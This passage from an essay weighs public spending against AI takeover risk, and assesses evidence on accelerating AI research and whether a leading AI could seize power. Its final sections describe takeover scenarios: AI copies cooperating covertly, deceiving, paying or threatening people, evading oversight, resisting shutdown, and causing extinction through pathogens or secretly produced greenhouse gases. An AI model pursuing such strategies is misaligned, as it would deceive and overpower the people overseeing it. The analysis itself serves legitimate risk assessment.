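| People now alive | 50,000 dollars | 24 in a million | 0.24% |
| People now alive and four centuries of births | 5,000 dollars | 33 in a million | 0.33% |
| People now alive and four centuries of births | 10,000 dollars | 17 in a million | 0.17% |

In the last row, Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 25 in a million is enough, so anyone who accepts it, expects the cost of saving a life to double, and gives full weight to the next four centuries should prefer the takeover programme. The table leaves out the descendants of the children whom health programmes save. Counting them would favour global health, but it is hard to say by how much, because parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive.

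Thorstad gives a reason in the interview for looking only four centuries ahead, even though humanity could last millions of years. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after surviving this one, because preventing one catastrophe leaves it exposed to the next. He compares preventing a catastrophe under these conditions to curing an illness in a patient in their nineties. People who think the current risk is high but still expect a vast future usually assume that the risk will soon fall by a factor of ten thousand or more and stay low for about a billion years. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He thinks its most popular defence assumes that a superintelligence will protect humanity from every later danger, and so depends on the explosive growth he doubts.

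He himself thinks the current risk is much lower than 20%. A lower risk makes a long future more likely, even without a time of perils, but it also means that spending can remove less risk.

When the possible future is large enough, expected-value calculations can favour almost any project that might save it, however small the chance of success. If 10^40 people might live, a project with one chance in 10^20 of saving them would save more lives in expectation than any malaria programme ever proposed. Thorstad is unsure what to make of such calculations. He thinks people are right to give very small probabilities little weight, but he admits that it is hard to write a decision rule that does so without causing other problems. A donor can use the table without solving this puzzle, because the stakes there are large but the probabilities are not astronomically small.

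### Does fear of a takeover crowd out present harms?

The complaint about distraction returned in the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate. He finds it odd that a post by a 27-year-old researcher started the panic and that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball cares less about the probabilities than about the framing, in which only the people who build the technology count as experts on it.

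Ball is persuasive about deference but less so about where the story came from, because he himself traces the warnings to Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

A more practical version of the worry concerns law. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and does not want talk of new legal regimes to distract from existing laws. But Khan also wrote that governments can and must pursue new efforts alongside enforcement. The commission costs less than half a billion dollars a year, so enforcing existing law against AI companies would take only a small part of a 10-billion-dollar budget, and legislators' time may be scarcer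 than money.

Thorstad says funders have narrowed "AI safety" to mean existential risk, so researchers who study the militarisation of AI or large-scale data theft find it harder to get grants and attention.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction argument step by step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

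- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to steer public debate towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Another premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

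Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to current problems. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

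Even if all four effects existed, they would not necessarily cause distraction, because people can pay more attention to both kinds of danger. Swoboda and colleagues cite Grunewald's 2023 finding that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady while concern about existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. They call this evidence suggestive, which is about right, because it shows that concern about AI ethics did not collapse, but that concern might have grown faster without the competition. The evidence also predates autumn 2026, when extinction took up far more of the news. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since work such as removing bias from training data may do little against a takeover.

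The best reply to the argument that fear of an AI takeover distracts from present harms is that the public can worry about two things at once. That reply works less well for money, because a government cannot spend the same 10 billion dollars twice. Someone who wants the money spent on present harms has a fair claim to it. They would need to support that claim with an estimate of how much fraud, bias or invasion of privacy the money would prevent, like GiveWell's estimates of deaths prevented, and the distraction argument does not include one.

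### Carelessness as the real danger

Another popular argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as haste, greed, gullibility and bad regulation. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those failings, so it doesn't need to spend much on takeover scenarios in particular. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and find gaps in two of its premises.

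One gap in this argument is that the need to correct the failings does not show that a government should spend little on preparing for a takeover. It could do both, and it may have to, because it cannot tell which failings matter most for a takeover without studying how one might happen. Similarly, a bank regulator who wants to prevent careless lending still has to know how banks collapse.

The other gap is in the premise that every existential risk from AI requires human failings. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and responsibly, and whose results become dangerous only when somebody combines them. A defender of the premise can answer that combining the results without enough thought was careless. But if every harmful outcome counts as proof of carelessness, the premise is true by definition, and the advice to reduce carelessness no longer offers any practical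 guidance.

People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. If experts are that fallible, relying on everyone to behave wisely is risky.

The argument is most useful as advice about what to fund. Protection for whistleblowers and well-trained inspectors would reduce ordinary accidents as well as the risk of a takeover, so sceptics and believers could both support funding them.

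### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst outcomes, so governments should prefer policies that help across a wide range of futures. They call their approach resilience, which means acting before a shock to limit the damage and being able to recover and adapt afterwards. They would put many of the defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter or a web browser can catch the fraud whoever wrote the message.

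An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of programmes that protect against many kinds of disaster. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 in the next twenty years. Covid killed roughly 20 million people, so the expected toll is about 6.7 million. A takeover programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 25 in a million would save about 200,000 people now alive, on average. A 10-billion-dollar resilience programme would save as many if it prevented 3% of the expected pandemic deaths, even if it was useless against AI. To save as many people as the same money spent on malaria nets, it would have to prevent 30% of those deaths, which is a lot to expect from 10 billion dollars.

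Humanity recovers from a pandemic like Covid and can recover from many computer attacks, but extinction is permanent. The more weight a person gives to future generations, the more the case for spending on resilience depends on how much it helps against the very worst cases.

People who expect a sudden takeoff doubt that defences which depend on recovering and learning from attacks would help much, because both take time. A hospital that takes thirty days to install security updates may manage if attackers need two months to exploit a new weakness, but it is too slow if AI lets them do it in a day. Unlike a virus, which mutates without a plan, a capable AI system could also search for gaps in a defence and wait until it had found enough of them. And if the defenders rely on AI systems with the same hidden flaw as the attacker, their protection could fail when they need it.

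This objection is strong against defences that depend on people responding, but much weaker against barriers already in place, such as offline backups, manual controls at power stations, and laboratory screening of synthetic DNA orders. These barriers work however fast a takeover happens, although a sufficiently capable system might find a way around them. So a government that wants resilience but takes a fast takeoff seriously should spend more on barriers and less on plans for recovery.

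Some measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would make a takeover harder to prevent if they are wrong about how fast one could happen. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because that creates single points of failure and deprives defenders of good tools. People who fear a sudden takeover usually want a few closely watched projects, since a halt is easier to enforce on five companies than on five thousand. If the 10 billion dollars helped spread capable models to every hospital and power company, it would strengthen those defenders but make a later halt harder. Paying them to install offline backups and manual controls would not make a halt harder.

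## How fast AI capability could grow

Premise 1 of the argument for spending, that AI ability could rise very fast, relies mainly on a feedback loop. AI systems can do part of AI research, so each improved system finds the next improvement sooner. AI ability could then surpass anything human researchers would have reached by themselves.

Such a loop does not have to accelerate. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and later ones may be so much harder that even a better researcher takes longer to find them. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of ability takes less or more time than the last. Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand, and even if the first takes 6 months, the total time can vary enormously.

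| Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | Next five | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 16.6 months | 2.8 months | 19.4 months |
| 0.9 times as long | 24.6 months | 14.5 months | 39.1 months |
| The same | 30 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 times as long | 4.5 years | 16.8 years | 21.3 years |

If the pattern in the top row continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. That can't happen in reality, so some limit must end the pattern, and people disagree about how soon. Bostrom's model is more extreme than the top row. As Thorstad describes it, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, capability has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and the curve approaches infinity at month 18. At that rate, each doubling takes about 0.58 times as long as the one before.

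Economists put the same question in terms of an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a company needs little computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Let E be the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1% and the company adds no staff or chips. If E stays constant, then

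length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1 − E)

An E of exactly 1 gives steady doublings. The 0.7 in the table corresponds to an E of about 1.5, and the 1.3 to about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with E above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid the better-known phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it differently. Two of them explain in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for systems that improve themselves without human help.

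### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires growth to speed up and then stay fast until machines are about as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Growth often speeds up for a while and then slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

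Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry put far more labour and money into them. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

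AI progress could accelerate even if AI became harder to improve at the same rate as chips did. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, so the eighteenfold fall took roughly 21 doublings, and each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the last. At that rate, an AI system twice as able would speed up the doublings as long as it added more than 14% to the research effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, provided that the amount of work people and machines can do grows even faster. But the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use suggest that AI algorithms get harder to improve much more quickly than chips did.

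Thorstad's third reason is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the process becomes only ten times as fast. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and he does not find it plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

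Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

His last reason is that ability seems to grow more slowly than the inputs to it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains in performance at best. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware has to explain what it means for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years.

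The results for chess and Go depend on the choice of scale. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in both games, are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. That is still slower than Bostrom's model requires, since it needs faster than exponential growth, but it weakens the claim that performance has lagged behind computing power.

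The physical limits matter much less if companies can keep finding better software for the chips they already own than if growth has to come from better chips. The strongest recent case for an explosion in AI capability is based on software improvements.

### Better software on the same chips

The research group Forethought has argued since 2025 that a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates even without added computing power, is a serious possibility. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits the feedback loop behind such an explosion into three links: more capable AI adds to the labour going into research, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The strengths of the three links multiply, so one weak link can stop progress from accelerating.

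Software progress does not seem to accelerate without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), that both estimate E is below 1 when only the effect of past discoveries is counted. Progress could still accelerate if AI systems that do research add enough to push E above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Past data suggest that algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so improving algorithms by 15% without slowing down has taken about 15% more effort. If a company doesn't add staff or chips, a model that scores one point higher therefore has to make research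 at least 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing.

The actual figure has been around 9% since companies launched coding agents. On this estimate, better AI provides about three-fifths of the extra effort needed for the next improvement, and the rest has to come from people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but they add that the 9% has been rising and that they cannot rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

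This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The studies they list give very different answers, partly because some cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while others cover the whole training process. Putting other growth rates into the same calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
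|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 18% | No |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 13% | No |
| 10-fold (whole process, a 2026 estimate) | 7% | Yes |

The dividing line is about 6.5-fold a year. Even accepting the highest published estimate would not be enough to conclude that the acceleration has already started, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the gain that each point has to bring. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also uncertain, because it is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported working 1.4 to 2 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic put the gain at roughly fourfold in a document on one of its models.

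In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of the computing power have typically been too high. This gives outsiders a reason to raise their estimates of algorithmic progress, because if recent models needed less computing power than assumed, the algorithms must have improved more. The inference holds only if the overestimates are larger for recent models than for older ones, since an equal error in both would not change the estimated rate of progress.

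### Would scarce computing power stop it?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of its models. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments, AI that does the thinking and coding a hundred times as fast would make the whole project slightly less than twice as fast.

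Economists would call labour and computing power complements in this example, because extra labour achieves little without more chips. But able researchers may learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments. To the extent that they can, thinking substitutes for computing power, and the loop can continue on a fixed stock of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test which of these is true. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models of how the companies combine labour and computing power, which gave different results. The economists who worked with Cunningham, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Four companies are a small sample, and the data end before AI agents did much research.

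Anthropic gave outside researchers unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

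Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson concludes that the finding, if right, counts against economists who expected scarce chips to cancel out the benefit of extra labour from the start, because progress doubled its pace when labour sped up but computing power did not. He does not think it settles the matter. Chip shortages could still begin to slow progress at three or ten times the old pace, and he always considered a later bottleneck the most plausible kind. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and writes that it "still could go either way".

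Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. AI companies would have gained much less from such a technique if their computing power had stopped growing, so past progress somewhat overstates how fast software could improve without more computing power. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for computing power to grow much. He calls on them to publish the data needed to check this.

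Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could end. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI improved the parts it was good at, then slow down. They call this a growth spurt, and it could be large enough to matter even if it ended well short of a thousandfold gain.

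The need for computing power probably makes an explosion in AI capability less likely, but does not rule it out. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company is not limited to the chips it has now. If the acceleration needed new chips, it would depend on factories and power stations, which makes a takeoff lasting days much harder to imagine than one lasting a year or two.

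### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help outsiders follow the loop as it develops. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 378 categories. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI divided each kind of work, and a separate copy rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

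The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, although Anthropic's own model did the grading. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, with the rest taking as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain may be larger, since Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but people were involved in every part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI systems cannot yet design their own successors without human help, and that it is not inevitable that they will.

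Tests of research ability have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report, based on AI companies' own documents, that models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. They also cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in choosing what to work on and in carrying it out. These results are hard to put on a common scale, and test problems differ from the real work of training a large model.

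In November, METR found a clearer weakness in tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who compares AI to electricity and the internet, was not surprised that they struggled with open-ended work.

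Models improve within months, so this weakness may not last. For now, it is consistent with the findings from inside Anthropic. A company can double its pace by having AI write the code and run the experiments while people still choose what to try. That gain is limited because choosing becomes the slow step, as in Thorstad's example of the steps that cannot speed up. An explosion would probably require AI to do the choosing too. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard for research directions when nobody knows for months whether one was good.

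### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Time horizons are the best-known record of how fast AI is improving. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

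Thorstad considers doubling every two years too slow for an explosion, because a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. Doubling every 3.6 months would produce the same gain in three years. If that trend continued from a starting point of 27-hour tasks, AI systems would be able to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 14 working years by late 2029.

However, Thorstad was writing about general intelligence, and a time horizon is a number of hours. A thousandfold longer horizon need not mean a thousandfold increase in intelligence, and it is unclear what such an increase would be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

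Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size. Without such a measure, whether growth is exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows exponentially in hours, but linearly if each doubling counts as one step. This is a problem both for Thorstad's comparison and for people who cite METR's figures as proof of an explosion. It is less of a problem for the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because their condition for acceleration is the same however they scale ability. Algorithmic efficiency also has a natural unit, the amount of computing power saved.

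The kind of acceleration in the top rows of the first table requires doubling times to get shorter, and on METR's measure they have. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Errors in timing the human testers probably do not explain the change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that such errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The uneven difficulty that Fithian found does not explain it either, since the doublings became faster after models had passed the easy stretch below 30 minutes.

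From 2024 to late 2026, METR's time horizon doubled roughly six times, while the doubling time fell from 185 days to 110. On average, each doubling took about 8% less time than the one before. If that trend continued, the next thousandfold gain would take a little over two years, instead of the three it would take at a constant 110 days per doubling. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks during the period.

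The speed-up may also have been a one-time increase. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later results. Three of the measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that a new technique raised the pace once. Some steadily accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, though, so the data don't rule out continuing acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

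Over these years, companies also increased their staff two- to threefold a year and their chips even faster. Shorter doubling times would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if the growth in staff and chips could not explain them.

This evidence makes it hard to justify setting p₁, the chance that AI ability rises very fast, close to zero. AI already does a large part of the research that improves it, progress at one leading company has probably doubled in speed, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. But a thousandfold gain over three years is slower than a takeoff of hours to months, and nobody has yet shown that the loop can sustain itself. Thorstad's objection to the philosopher David Chalmers applies here. Chalmers cited Alan Turing's work as evidence that a small gain in intelligence can lead to a much larger gain in the machines designed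 with it. Thorstad replied that one early success cannot show that such gains will continue. The 2026 data are far better evidence than the Turing example, but they still cover only a short part of the growth curve.

Progress might be dangerously fast even without an explosion. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it did not keep accelerating. If he means relative to today's pace, the horizon would double every 1.2 to 1.8 months and grow a thousandfold in 12 to 18 months. If he means relative to the pace people would manage without AI, Anthropic may already have much of that gain.

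Faster AI research also may not speed up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Growiec and Prettner expect that even in a fully automated economy, output would grow only about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, or 20 to 30% a year. At 30%, output would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold. They assume that hardware will keep improving at about its historical pace and that energy shortages will not limit growth.

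The clearest sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be several doublings of AI capability in a row, each taking less time than the last, while companies added staff and chips no faster than before. The evidence would be stronger if algorithmic efficiency showed the same pattern, and if models improved as quickly at choosing research directions as at writing code. Another sign would be algorithms improving at the same pace after growth in computing power slowed. Companies hold most of the data outsiders would need to detect these signs, including how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI agents.

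Counting from November 2026, four more doublings at a steady 3.6 months each would take until early 2028. If each took 8% less time than the last, they would finish less than three months sooner, and the gaps between model releases could easily hide the difference. If each took 0.7 times as long as the last, they would finish by June 2027. In that case, an attentive observer might suspect an explosion after two doublings, and it would be hard to deny by the end of the fourth. A thousandfold gain takes roughly ten doublings, and the remaining six would take less than two months.

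## Whether an AI that pulled ahead could and would take over

A large lead in ability is dangerous only if an AI system could and would use it to take power. These are premises 2 and 3 of the argument for spending, and they need different kinds of evidence. People can at least estimate the computing power, money or military force a takeover would require, but they cannot examine the goals of a system that does not exist yet.

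### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines systems that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and supposes for the sake of argument that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

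Karnofsky's figure is based on a much larger training run than those of recent Claude models, most of which took fewer than 10^26 operations. At a rough guess, one copy running continuously uses 10^13 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would run about 300,000 copies for a year. But a company can own far more computing power than it uses to train one model. A million chips, each performing 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could run 30 million copies at once. There could therefore be enough copies for Karnofsky's argument, but each would also have to match a skilled person, and today's models still lack judgement.

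The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Karnofsky expects that switching off the computers would be harder than it sounds, because businesses and armies would already depend on AI systems for much of their work. The systems could also pay, deceive or threaten people to get computers that looked like an ordinary company's. He compares them to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks and wait until enough of them can act together. There would probably be warning signs, but people can go from peace to civil war quickly.

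The comparison assumes that the systems share a goal and can agree on when to act without their owners noticing. Karnofsky leaves to later essays the question of why the systems would want to rebel.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. They asked whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

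The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread. They found disease harder to dismiss, because they thought engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone exposed to them. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out extreme warming either, if an AI system had factories make huge quantities of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide and hid this from international monitors.

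Vermeer says an AI system would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep working after society had collapsed. He still thinks somebody could build a system that could do all four, perhaps unintentionally. He supports safety research but opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose too many benefits.

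The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with specific obstacles. But the team chose dangers that people already understand, and a very capable system might find another, as the Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. A commenter on the reply asked for an example of another method, which is fair because no study could rule out methods that nobody can describe.

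### Control without extinction

The Observatory's more important criticism is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could then take any amount of time to do anything else, including killing people.

Conquering the world would be much harder than conquering the Netherlands. The German occupation there followed an invasion by the German army, and Allied armies ended it five years later. To gain lasting control, an AI system would have to disarm or win over every nuclear-armed state so that no outside power could reverse the takeover. It might have to kill far fewer people than in RAND's scenarios, but it could not leave any major country outside its control.

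An AI that took over might keep people alive if it still needed them to run power stations and chip factories. It could pay or coerce them to do this work. The workers would have some power to strike or sabotage the system, but many human governments have ruled for decades over people who disliked them.

RAND's findings are therefore more relevant to L, the loss from a takeover, than to p₂, the chance that a system that had pulled ahead could carry one out. The first worked example assumed that a takeover would kill 100 million people, a little over 1% of humanity, so its result doesn't depend on whether extinction is possible.

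### How large a lead

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a system six months ahead of its rivals has a time horizon about three times as long. If the leader can do 27-hour tasks, its rivals can do tasks of eight or nine hours. That would be a valuable commercial advantage, but it hardly seems enough to defeat everyone else.

An accelerating takeoff would be different. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and every developer follows the same path but starts on a different date.

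| Lead over rivals | Ratio of time horizons if doublings stay at 3.6 months | Ratio after the leader's tenth doubling if they keep getting shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 14 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 85 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 300 |
| 12 months | 10 | 1,100 |

If doublings are steady, the ratio between the leader and its rivals never changes, but if they accelerate, even a one-month lead eventually becomes large unless the rivals copy the leader's methods. This is why p₂, which is conditional on a rapid lead, can be high.

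The leader's share of computing power matters too. A leader with a tenth of the world's AI chips must get nine times as much from each chip as its rivals do to match all of them combined, while one with a quarter of the chips needs only three times as much. A time horizon three times as long does not necessarily mean three times the output, but a concentration of chips could still make a modest lead dangerous.

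Turning a lead in ability into resources also takes time. A project with 0.01% of the world's resources would have to grow 10,000-fold to match everyone else's. At 30% a year, the rate Growiec and Prettner consider possible for a fully automated economy, that would take 35 years, even if nobody else grew. To take over within months, the system would have to take control of computers, money or weapons that already exist, or persuade people to hand them over.

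An AI that had gained its owners' trust might not need to defeat them to take control, because people may hand over much of it voluntarily. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to let AI systems make more and more decisions because competitors that do so will have lower costs. They think the change would be irreversible, since AI abilities would grow much faster than human ones.

### Rival systems and better defences

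Growiec and Prettner also expect power to concentrate among the AI systems themselves. A person's abilities stay in one brain, but a company can copy software onto every available computer. Small differences between systems could therefore grow as the better ones gained more computing power and improved themselves, until one system dominated the rest.

One AI system could pull far ahead of the others, but copying alone does not favour the leader, because its rivals can copy their systems too. The leader pulls away only if its growth accelerates or its share of the chips rises. It might gain that share by earning more money, but governments could limit how many chips one company controls. The paper says only that one system "may dominate the others".

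Having several equally strong AI systems would not necessarily make humans safe. Growiec and Prettner expect people to do badly in that case too, as the systems compete for resources. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power among AI systems does not protect humans if the systems cooperate against them. But systems with different goals might also have reasons to expose one another. A company could use a rival's model to monitor its own, which would make a shared flaw less likely but not rule it out.

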